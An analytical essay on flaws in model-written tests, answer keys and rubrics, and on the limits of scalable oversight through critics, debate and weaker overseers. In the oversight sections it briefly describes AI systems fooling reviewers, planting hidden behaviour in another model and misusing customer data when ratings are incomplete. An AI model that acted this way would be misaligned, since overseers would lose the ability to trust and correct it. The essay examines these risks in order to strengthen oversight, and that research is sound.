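When the boundary of a category is unclear, someone has to write down what counts as correct. Developers increasingly have a language model write this standard, such as unit tests for a programming task, an answer key for an exam question or a rubric (a list of grading criteria) for an essay. They then check every answer against it.

Tests, answer keys and rewards each define a set of acceptable answers, because any answer that passes counts as correct. An answer key lists these answers. Infinitely many programs can solve the same task, so a test suite defines the set indirectly, as every program that passes all the tests.

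A model that is good at judging single programs may still write a bad test suite. A mistaken judgment affects only one program, but a test with the wrong expected value rejects every correct program. Suppose a model writes suites of ten tests and gets each expected value right 87% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all ten are right is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, so about three-quarters of its suites would reject every correct program.

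### Suites that reject correct programs

Chen and colleagues compared the two abilities on HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, each with an unusually thorough test suite. Two Qwen2.5 models wrote 2,464 programs for these tasks; 1,560 passed the benchmark's tests and 904 failed. The tests don't prove whether a program is correct, so a few of these labels may be wrong.

Each model in the study then had two roles. As a judge, it read a task description and one program from this pool and decided whether the program was correct. As a test writer, it read only the description and wrote a test suite, which the researchers ran on the pooled programs for that task. The models did not reason before answering.

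| Qwen2.5 model | Judging F1 | F1 of its suites | Correct programs its suites accept | Wrong programs its suites reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.763 | 0.484 | 33% | 94% |
| 7B | 0.853 | 0.311 | 19% | 98% |
| 14B | 0.742 | 0.442 | 29% | 97% |
| 72B | 0.895 | 0.586 | 42% | 97% |

The suites reject most of the correct programs. They also reject wrong programs at a high rate, but this is weak evidence of quality, because a suite that rejected every program would reject 100% of the wrong ones.

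The judging scores are high partly because about 63% of the programs in the pool are correct. A judge that accepted every program would have an F1 of 0.78. The 3B and 14B models scored below that, while the 7B and 72B models scored well above it, as did GPT-5.1 (0.87) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.93). The test suites that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote accepted only 36% and 44% of the correct programs, so these two models did judge programs better than they wrote tests.

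Results were similar on MBPP+, a second benchmark with 378 tasks, where the Qwen2.5 suites accepted 21–44% of correct programs. Rewording the request helped the 14B model. On HumanEval+, the best of four prompts raised the share of correct programs its suites accepted from 29% to 50.5%, but they still rejected about half.

Most test suites were either nearly right or useless. Those that accepted the benchmark's own reference solution rejected at most about 5% of the other correct programs. To find out what was wrong with the rest, Chen and colleagues examined 164 suites, one per task, that the 14B model wrote with a stricter prompt. Of these, 34 accepted the reference solution, 15 crashed, and 115 ran properly but contained at least one test that the reference solution failed.

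### A requirement the task never stated

One of the faulty suites was for a function called `separate_paren_groups`, which splits a string of brackets into its separate groups. Given "() (())", it should return "()" and "(())". The description does not say what should happen if a bracket has no partner. This shortened suite makes the same kind of mistake as the model's:

```python
def check(candidate):
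    assert candidate("() (())") == ["()", "(())"]
    try:
        candidate("(()")
        assert False
    except ValueError:
        pass
```

The first test is fine. The second calls the function with a string that has an unclosed bracket and requires a `ValueError`, Python's standard error for an unsuitable value. If the function returns anything, the program reaches `assert False` and fails. The reference solution doesn't raise an error, so it fails the suite.

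Many programmers would consider raising such an error good practice, but the description doesn't say whether to raise one, so the acceptable set includes programs that do and programs that don't. The suite rejects every program that doesn't, including the reference solution. A judge can avoid this mistake more easily because it compares a finished program with the description and doesn't have to invent inputs or decide how a program should handle them.

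Reasoning before answering removed most listing errors on the word puzzles, but it was less reliable for writing tests. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 write test suites for 80 of the HumanEval+ tasks, with and without low-effort reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning | Correct programs accepted | F1 of the suites | Judging F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Off | 39% | 0.558 | 0.867 |
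| GPT-5.1 | On | 32% | 0.477 | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 49% | 0.650 | 0.924 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 79% | 0.864 | 0.960 |

Opus's suites improved a great deal but still rejected a fifth of the correct programs. GPT-5.1's suites did not improve, possibly because reasoning led the model to add requirements that were not in the description. Their apparent decline could be due to chance. The experiment used only the low reasoning setting, so more reasoning might still help.

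### Discarding or repairing faulty suites

A simple way to find good test suites is to run a program known to be correct through each one and discard any suite that rejects it. This works because a suite that accepts one correct program usually accepts others. Chen and colleagues used the reference solution for this check.

| Test writer | False rejection rate, all suites | False rejection rate, surviving suites | Suites that survive | Wrong programs the survivors reject |
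|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 4.3% | 35% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 5.1% | 20% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71% | 2.5% | 27% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 1.4% | 39% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.0% | 13% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 0.0% | 5% | 54% |

The check cuts the false rejection rate to about 5% or less for every model. The paper's abstract gives the starting range as 58–92%, but its table lists 95% for Mistral-7B. The check also leaves most tasks without a test suite. The tasks that keep one are probably easier, so the low error rates may not apply to the rest.

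The suites that pass the check also reject fewer wrong programs than the full collection did, because the discarded suites rejected almost everything. A lenient suite can pass too. Only eight of Mistral-7B's suites passed, and two of those accepted every program. Running a few programs known to be wrong would identify such suites.

The second method keeps the faulty suites and corrects them. Suppose a test gives `separate_paren_groups` the string "(()())" and expects two groups. The right answer is one group, because the outer brackets enclose everything. The expected value is wrong, but the input is a good choice, since it would expose a program that splits the string too early. The repair works as follows:

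1. Run the reference solution on the input of each test.
2. If its result differs from the expected value, replace the expected value with the result. Do not delete any tests.
3. Run the reference solution through the corrected suite, and keep the suite if it now passes.
4. Measure the suite's errors on other programs, because the repair has forced it to agree with the reference solution.

This raised the number of the 14B model's 164 suites that survived from 34 (20.7%) to 113 (69.0%). The false rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 3.6%, while the share of wrong programs rejected stayed at about 95%. The model had therefore chosen inputs that exposed wrong programs but often miscalculated the results. Weaker test writers gained more. The number of usable suites grew 4.7 times for Llama-3.2-3B, 6.9 times for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.6 times for Mistral-7B, and none of Mistral's repaired suites accepted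 everything.

The suites that still failed all contained invented error requirements like the one above. Such a test has no expected value to replace, so it can only be removed. When Chen and colleagues removed these tests, the surviving share rose to 0.819.

These results depend partly on which models wrote the programs in the pool. Qwen models wrote all of them, so Qwen's test suites were run on programs in a familiar style. The researchers then collected 1,781 correct programs from three other model families. The 14B model's suites that passed the check without repair rejected 6.4% of these programs, compared with 1.0% in the original pool. For repaired suites, the rate rose from 3.6% to 7.5% with Qwen2.5-14B as the test writer, from 3.5% to 12.3% with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5.9% to 16.1% with Mistral-7B. These rates are still far below those of unchecked suites, but they suggest that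 some tests depend on details of one solution.

The repair can add such details. If a test contains an input that the description doesn't cover, the reference solution still returns an output, and the corrected test then requires every other program to return the same output. The repair also copies any bug in the reference solution.

Both methods need an existing correct program. People building a benchmark from solved tasks or rewriting an old, working program already have one, but for people working on an unsolved task, a correct program is what they are trying to produce. A few input–output pairs checked by hand can replace the reference solution, but they will catch fewer of the faulty test suites.

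### Tests written by people

Tests can accept a reference solution and still reject many other correct ones. OpenAI found this when it audited two coding benchmarks with tests written by human programmers. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. In each, a model reads a bug report and changes the code, and the benchmark runs the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. The developers' fix passes those tests, so checking them against a known-correct program would not rule out any of the problems.

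OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is at least about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description did not mention.

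One problem involves changing a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. The description never mentions this name, so a working solution with a different function name fails before the first test runs. In another problem, the tests check fixes for three separate bugs, but the description covers only one of them.

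These flaws remained despite careful review. When OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts examined each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. These totals exclude any flawed tasks that the filter missed. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that an independent audit of the whole set classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

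For 9.4% of the tasks, though, the engineers said the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. This helps explain how the best models reached a pass rate of 80.3% when only about 70% of the benchmark's tasks are sound. Those models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

Memorization may explain other passes. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. One task's tests required a specific parameter name, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the name from the project's release notes. Tests tied to one solution favor a model that has seen that solution over one that solves the problem in its own way.

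OpenAI says the tests are strict because developers write them to confirm a specific change, not to define every acceptable way of making it. The HumanEval+ tasks are short functions whose descriptions usually determine what they should return. Larger projects leave more choices open, including names, file structure and error messages, so one correct solution is a weaker guide to the others. A test suite for such a task needs to be checked against several correct solutions written independently by people or models.

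### Rubrics with missing and unnecessary criteria

Essays, medical advice and legal memos have no tests to run, so developers often have a judge grade them with a rubric. If a response must meet every criterion, an unnecessary criterion shrinks the set of accepted responses and a missing one enlarges it. A missing entry in an answer key has the opposite effect and shrinks the set. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples in which incorrect responses pass because a criterion is missing or too vague.

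In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much the source of a rubric matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. A model then judged which response in each pair was better, using no rubric, a rubric it had written itself, or one written by people. The human rubrics had two to ten yes-or-no criteria, and their writers had seen only the instruction, not the responses.

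| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why some judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and a human rubric would probably help less on ordinary pairs. Still, the same judge gained 22 to 28 points from a better rubric, so most of its errors came from the criteria rather than how it applied them.

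One instruction asked for Java code that would translate database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human-written rubric required the response to acknowledge this and say which queries it covered. The model-written rubric required the code to handle every case and to use specific libraries that the user had not mentioned. With the model's rubric, the judge preferred a response that claimed to handle everything but provided only a partial converter over one that was honest about its limited scope.

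Zhang and colleagues found that, across five methods of generating rubrics, the models' criteria covered 26–54% of the human ones, and 54–76% of the models' criteria matched no human criterion. They call this second share the hallucination rate, but some of the unmatched criteria may have been reasonable, because the human rubrics included only essential points on which the annotators agreed. Generating more rubrics did not help; GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics per instruction and 46.8% with 32.

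Model-written rubrics show a similar weakness in specialist subjects. In *RubricRAG* (2026), Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for medical questions that captured the questions' general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria. When it was given rubrics for similar questions as examples, its own came closer to the human versions. Rubrics also vary with the model that writes them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that rubrics from one model are consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models.

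A newer model was better at thinking of criteria than at choosing among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write grading criteria for legal reviews of company documents. It searched the documents in several ways, such as clause by clause or by following one company name across files. On four test tasks, the pooled criteria covered 87.6% of those in experts' rubrics, which had 58 to 73 criteria each. A usable rubric has to be much shorter than the pool, but when a ranking program selected 60 criteria without seeing the experts' rubric, coverage fell to 34.9%. A selection made with the experts' rubric in view showed that 60 criteria were enough to keep the full 87.6%.

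This suggests that selection is now the harder step, but the ranking method was crude. It scored each criterion by its similarity to its nearest neighbours in the pool, which favours near-duplicates over rare but important points. A model that judged each criterion on its merits might have chosen better. The same model also decided which criteria matched the experts', with no human check, and the experiment covered only four tasks. The advantage of searching in different ways over repeated sampling is easier to trust, because the patent experiment had a similar result.

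### Training on a model-written key

A faulty answer key does more lasting damage when it supplies the reward in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model answers many questions, an automatic checker grades each answer, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. Training therefore encourages any wrong answer the key includes and gives no reward for a correct answer it omits.

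Chen and colleagues measured the effect by training pairs of Qwen2.5-3B copies that differed only in the answer key used to reward them. Qwen2.5-14B wrote one key in a single attempt, and the other was a reference key. They trained six pairs on each of two tasks.

In the number task, the model had to give one whole number that satisfied a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. A program computed the exact set of valid numbers for each reference key. In the synonym task, the model had to give one word with a stated meaning, and the reference keys were the word sets in WordNet.

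| Task | Recall of the model-written key | Accuracy before training | After training on the model-written key | After training on the reference key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 93% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 1.9 points |
| Synonyms | 51% | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 18.5 points |

The reference key did better in all six pairs on both tasks. If the choice of key made no difference, six results in the same direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

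Only the number task gives a clean estimate of how much is lost by training with a model-written key. Its reference key contains every correct number and no wrong ones, and the 60 rules used for testing did not appear in training. The loss was modest. The model-written key produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the exact key did, although the trained model gave wrong answers 4.7% of the time instead of 2.8%. In individual pairs, the difference ranged from 0.1 to 3.2 points. (Parts of the paper still give an average of 2.3 points, from an earlier and noisier measurement.) Writing a key for this task is easy, so the result shows that there is a loss but not how large it would be on other tasks. Since each rule is simple to express in code, a developer could have avoided the problem by asking the model for a program instead of a list.

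The synonym figure is harder to interpret because WordNet was both the reference key and the standard for the final score. One copy of the model trained on the same list that the researchers used to test it. The other copy lost points whenever it gave a genuine synonym that WordNet lacks, even if its own key had rewarded that word.

After training on the model-written key, 27.4% of answers were not listed in WordNet's sets, compared with 8.9% after training on the reference key. Some of these unlisted answers may still be real synonyms. If 10% of them were real synonyms for the copy trained on the reference key, the copy trained on the model-written key would be more accurate only if more than about 71% of its own unlisted answers were too. That seems unlikely, but it is a smaller share than the "almost all" that the paper says a reversal would need. No people have checked these answers,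 so the 18.5-point difference measures lost agreement with WordNet, and the loss of real accuracy could be much smaller.

With the same caution, the synonym experiment suggests that a bad key also harms more capable models. Chen and colleagues repeated it with larger Qwen2.5 models and with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, using the same keys and three pairs of runs for each. The differences ranged from 23 to 32 points. The 72B model's score fell from 74.0% before training to 70.1% after training on the 14B model's key. A developer watching the reward would not have noticed the drop, because the reward measures agreement with the faulty key.

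Omissions from the answer key probably did less harm here than they would in other kinds of training. The synonym key lacked about half of WordNet's words, but only about 12% of the trained model's correct answers went unrewarded, because the model mostly gave common words that the key included. A model that has to give only one answer can learn to pick one in the key. Chen and colleagues had predicted that training would suppress correct answers missing from the key and reduce the variety of correct answers, but neither effect appeared in these short runs. They did not train a model to produce complete sets, where every correct answer missing from the key would count against the model each time it gave a complete list.

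## What the judging advantage implies for oversight

People increasingly have to supervise AI systems doing work they could not do themselves. Some propose that they check the results, arguing that evaluation is easier than generation. The experiments on answer sets seem to support this only in part. Models judge single candidates better than they list whole sets, but a supervisor usually also wants to know that nothing important is missing, and the judging advantage does not extend to detecting omissions.

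### The case for supervising by checking

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. In their scheme, a person rates an AI agent's results, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains on those predictions. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things that they cannot do themselves.

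Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for results that are too complex for a person to rate alone. In this method, agents trained on easier tasks help the person evaluate harder ones. Suppose an agent writes a fantasy novel. One helper could summarise the plot, another could check the grammar, and a third could describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so the person can train the helpers first.

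They also named an exception, the bare yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to check as to produce. Asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier again.

Leike later gave a fuller defence in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly. A paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS may take over 1,000 hours to write, while its reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

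Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee found all of a paper's flaws. Still, the reviewers agreed more often than they would have by chance, with about a hundredth of the authors' effort.

The essay also argues that if AI safety research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved a problem would be unable to convince the others. Leike argues that people need to supervise ever stronger systems by judging their work only until AI systems can do much of the research on supervising their successors. He does not claim that this approach will work forever.

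### What the critics dispute

For some tasks, checking is harder than producing. It is easy to write a program that stops, such as one that only prints a word, but no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Sudoku suggests that checking is easier than producing because it belongs to a class of problems that mathematicians define by how easy their solutions are to check.

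A supervisor can avoid this difficulty by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously stop and asking for a simpler one. This works well if the author is cooperative, but less well if the author has learned to make faulty programs look obviously correct.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is by John Wentworth, a researcher sceptical of delegating safety work to AI. He suggests that Paul Christiano, who helped develop several of these oversight methods, thinks verification is generally easy, which would make delegation workable almost everywhere. Wentworth doubts that verification is so easy, and gives the example that buyers may never notice flaws in household goods such as keyboards and refrigerators.

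The usual reply is that unnoticed flaws don't refute the claim that checking is easier than producing. They would refute it only if building a better refrigerator were easier than noticing what is wrong with this one. Both sides can be right, but oversight depends on whether checking is easy enough for the people who have to do it. If producing a piece of work takes 1,000 hours and checking it properly takes 100, checking is far easier, but a supervisor with ten hours still can't do it.

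Leike's essay acknowledges several cases in which judging an answer may not be easier than producing one. Consumers can't measure the ingredients of a nutritional supplement, so the market is full of poor products. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden behaviour in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it. When code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch may even be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

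A commenter in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that training an AI system to write safety proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. On this view, a judging advantage measured on ordinary work is weak evidence of an advantage on work produced under such training.

### From the experiments to a weaker overseer

The experiments behind the judging advantage mostly tested the same model as both author and judge. Chen and colleagues compared how well a model judged words with how well it listed them, whereas oversight requires a weaker judge to assess a stronger author. In one suggestive comparison across models, their 3B model had an F1 of 0.60 when judging words, higher than the 72B model's 0.48 when listing them.

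However, the small model judged all fifteen words in each puzzle, most of which the large model may have handled correctly. To work as an overseer, it would have to recognise the large model's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues' experiments on mathematics suggest that a model's mistakes get harder to recognise as the model improves.

The candidates were also easier to judge than those an overseer is likely to face. Researchers chose many of the wrong synonyms and planted the errors in the lists, so these errors had not been selected for their ability to fool a judge. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, an author that tries 50 different wrong answers has a 92% chance of finding at least one that the judge accepts. Training against a judge finds such answers more efficiently, because each accepted answer makes the author more likely to produce similar ones.

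*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for coding agents, treats every verifier as an imperfect substitute for what people want and argues that training widens the difference. After a model has been trained against a judge, the judge's error rate should therefore be measured again on that model's outputs, much as a filter needs to be tested on candidates from the generator it is used with.

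Another difficulty is that a membership judgment covers only items already in the answer. A judge who confirms every sentence of a report may still miss problems that the report leaves out.

Finally, the judge in a word puzzle receives the rule along with the word, but someone asked whether an AI system is safe to release must first decide what "safe" covers. Chen and colleagues argue that verification takes little effort only once such a standard exists, and that being good at applying a standard does not make a model good at writing one. For example, the test suites in their study rejected most correct programs.

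Leike and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2018. They pointed out that when a person divides an evaluation among several helpers, the parts have to cover everything that matters, or training may push the neglected part in any direction. For example, if a company rates a coding agent on speed and correctness but not on privacy, the agent may learn to copy customer records wherever this makes its programs faster, even if every rating is accurate.

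Weaker overseers may still be useful despite these objections. Razin and colleagues' Hamiltonian-cycle experiment showed that a model can recognise solutions it cannot produce. But this has to be shown separately for each kind of work, and the comparison between judging and listing cannot show it.

### A critique is a list of flaws

Many proposals give the overseer an AI critic to point out flaws in a piece of work. Saying whether an answer contains a flaw takes one judgment, but a full critique has to name every real flaw and nothing else. The flaws therefore form an acceptable set, and a critique can fail by omission, when it misses a flaw, or by over-inclusion, when it invents one.

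Suppose a program has five bugs. A cautious critic reports three of them and one false alarm, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60. A less cautious critic reports four of them and six false alarms, for a lower precision of 0.40 but a higher recall of 0.80. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how quickly the programmer can dismiss a false alarm.

An early study from OpenAI tested whether critics help people find flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise what a text says about a topic and to criticise such summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with eight critiques from the model. The table gives the results for summaries in which people had deliberately included a subtle flaw.

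| Deliberately misleading summaries | Labeller alone | Labeller with model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the summary's author considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average number of valid critiques | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques helped labellers find more flaws with almost no loss of precision. But even with the critiques, labellers missed the intended flaw more than half the time, so when a labeller found no flaw, that was only weak evidence that the summary had none.

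Most of the model's critiques concerned something the summary had left out, which shows that critics can sometimes find omissions. Here the critic had the original text, which contained every missing point. The same critic would have had a harder time checking a list drawn from memory. We also can't tell from the study what share of all the omissions the critiques identified, because nobody had a complete list of them.

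Saunders and colleagues then compared how well the same model could generate answers, discriminate (decide whether an answer has a flaw) and critique (name a flaw in words). A model that discriminates better than it critiques may detect a flaw without being able to tell a person what it is. Larger models generally wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that critiquing was catching up with discriminating. They took this to mean that even large models had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques.

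In his essay, Leike calls the gap surprisingly small and reports that his colleagues later struggled to reproduce it cleanly. He also finds it worrying that the gap did not shrink as models grew. The gap resembles the one between judging and listing, although Saunders and colleagues did not compare the two. Their critic had to name only one flaw, so a test that required it to name every flaw would probably have shown a larger gap.

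Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find than ordinary mistakes. The same programmers then compared critiques of the code they had altered, and CriticGPT trained on their ratings.

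CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers who spent about 50 minutes on each task. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers were the contractors OpenAI normally used, so the comparison doesn't show how the best human reviewers would have done.

McAleese and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, which they compare to recall, separately from invented bugs and trivial complaints. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. To manage this trade-off, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

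reward-model score + λ × number of highlighted passages.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs and raise more false alarms. A middle setting gave about four comments per critique. Training improved the critic, but someone still had to choose how many false alarms to accept for each additional bug found.

Teams of a programmer and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. When the programmers received a critique to edit, they often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. They mainly filtered the model's list of flaws, which improved precision but left the team largely dependent on the model for recall.

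Every bug in the two test sets was already known to someone, because a programmer had inserted each bug in one set and a reviewer had caught each bug in the other. But unnoticed flaws certainly existed, since CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless". Newer critics are probably much better than these, but a count of the bugs they find still does not show how many remain.

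### Debates and games with a stronger opponent

Debate is a way to supervise an AI system that has more knowledge than its judge. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides which argument is better. Each system is more likely to win if it exposes the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Early experiments on debate avoided the problem of omissions. McAleese and colleagues note that most of them used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The options always included the right answer, so the judge only had to choose between candidates. Success on such a test is evidence about judging arguments, but it is little evidence about whether a debate would reveal an answer that neither side mentioned.

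*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) examines what happens when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. It treats oversight as a game and gives each player an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. A player's rating in a particular game rises with its general ability only within a certain range. Below that range the model is too weak to play properly, and above it more ability no longer helps.

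The paper fitted this model to four games and used it to calculate how often oversight would succeed when the stronger system had a 400-point advantage in general ability. In chess, a player 400 points behind would be expected to score about 9%.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

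These figures take into account the use of intermediate overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed, which adds chances to fail. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of five succeeds 59% of the time. Even with the number of steps that Engels calculated would give the best overall chance, success rates fell further for stronger systems.

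Debate's much higher rate is consistent with judging being easier than searching. The judge in a debate is given the arguments, whereas an overseer looking for a backdoor in code has to find it. Engels's results don't establish this explanation, because the games differ in many other ways. Even in debate, oversight succeeds only about half the time, which is far too low to rely on when a failure would be serious.

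Other recent work is about how to measure oversight. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other methods. They propose scoring every method by how strongly it favours an agent that tells the truth over one that deceives, and they demonstrate the score on debate. Such a score would need an additional check for completeness, because an agent can leave out a serious problem without saying anything false.

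There is still little evidence from realistic work. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the support for debate as mainly theoretical and considers it too early to rank oversight methods for agents in everyday use. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which teams of people and models answered questions better than either alone, but notes that other researchers found the benefit depended heavily on the task.

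The review also covers process reward models, which check each step of a solution instead of only the result. They have worked best in mathematics, where each step can be right or wrong on its own. Open-ended work often lacks such clear steps. The results on lists imply another limit, which the review does not discuss. A model that checks each written step may approve them all without noticing that the agent skipped a necessary one, such as backing up files before deleting them.

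### Rewarding an opponent for naming what is missing

An opponent can turn an omission into something a judge can check. In the earlier example, a judge could test dozens of numbers without discovering that 88 was missing from the list. But if an opponent objects that 88 is missing, the judge only has to test 88.

Leike and colleagues describe the general idea with a logical formula. Ordinary checking resembles the statement "there is an x such that φ(x) is true", where the AI system supplies x and the person checks it. Adding a second agent makes it possible to address statements of the form

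∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

which means that there is an x for which φ(x, y) holds whatever y is. Let x be the author's list and y the opponent's proposed addition. Let φ be true if every entry on the list is correct and y is not a correct answer missing from it. If the list is incomplete, a sufficiently capable opponent can name a y that makes φ false, and the judge has one extra candidate to check.

Leike and colleagues propose something similar for evaluation criteria, though they do not apply the formula to lists of answers. In their proposal, one agent divides an evaluation into parts, and another suggests aspects that the first has left out.

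The method depends on problems being easier to confirm than to find, which Saunders and colleagues illustrate with software bugs. In computer security, the opponent may not need to persuade anyone, because a successful attack on a test copy of the system proves that the flaw exists. Disputes about lists can sometimes be settled just as firmly. For example, a map proves that a list of countries bordering Germany is incomplete if it lacks Luxembourg.

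If the opponent objects to nothing, however, the list may be complete or the opponent may have missed something. Suppose half of all lists are incomplete, the opponent finds an omission in 60% of those, and the judge makes no mistakes. When the opponent finds no omission, the chance that the list is incomplete falls from 50% to 29%. If a second opponent with the same success rate and independent errors also finds none, the chance falls to 14%, but it stays at 29% if the second opponent is a copy that always misses the same omissions.

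An opponent may miss an answer for the same reason the author did, since finding a missing item is itself a form of listing. This is particularly likely if the opponent was trained on the same data or given the same search tools. It would be better to give the opponent different sources, such as records the author never consulted.

The reward also affects what the opponent names. Suppose it gains r points for each addition that the judge accepts and loses c points for each one that the judge rejects. If it thinks an addition has a probability p of being accepted, naming it pays only when

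p > c / (r + c).

If the gain for a correct item equals the loss for a wrong one, the opponent will name only items to which it assigns more than a 50% chance of being correct, so it will omit one with a 30% chance. Reducing the loss to a ninth of the gain lowers the threshold to 10%. The judge will then see more of the doubtful items, but must check up to ten of them for each correct one. Every choice of reward involves this trade-off between missed items and false alarms.

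This formula uses the chance that the judge will accept an item, which may differ from the chance that it is correct. If the judge often accepts near misses, the opponent can earn points by searching for them. The list will then grow longer and less accurate, even though the dispute will appear to have repaired it. A judge who can consult a reliable source is less vulnerable to this than one who must rely on the opponent's argument.

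When people disagree about what belongs in a category, as they do about whether chess is a sport, an opponent's objection can show that the definition is unclear but cannot settle how to define the category.

These conclusions combine the logic of debate with the results on lists. None of the studies above trained an opponent specifically to find missing answers and measured how many it found. A useful experiment would give opponents different sources, reward them for verified additions, and test them on questions with complete answer keys. It should include lists that are already complete, since GPT-5.1 added words to most such lists in the synonym test.

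### What a reviewer's approval certifies

The experiments did not involve real safety audits, so applying their results to audits is an inference. But audits often depend on lists of things such as incidents, hazards or tests, and the difference between checking entries and finding missing ones applies to all of them.

Suppose an AI company must report every time in the past three months that one of its agents used a password without permission. It gives an auditor a list of 35 incidents, and the auditor confirms each one against the company's logs. This is good evidence that the listed incidents are real, but it barely helps the auditor tell whether there were 35 incidents or 50. What the auditor can conclude about completeness depends on what else the review included.

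| What the reviewer did | What approval supports | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compared every listed incident with the logs | The listed incidents happened as described | Any incident not on the list |
| Applied a tested search rule to every log from the period | The list includes every logged incident that fits the rule | Incidents that nobody logged or that the rule does not cover |
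| Had an independent team look for unlisted incidents, without success | The team would probably have found an incident of a kind it is good at finding | Incidents outside the team's access or experience |
| Compared a safety report with a fixed checklist | The report deals adequately with each item on the checklist | Hazards that the checklist omits |

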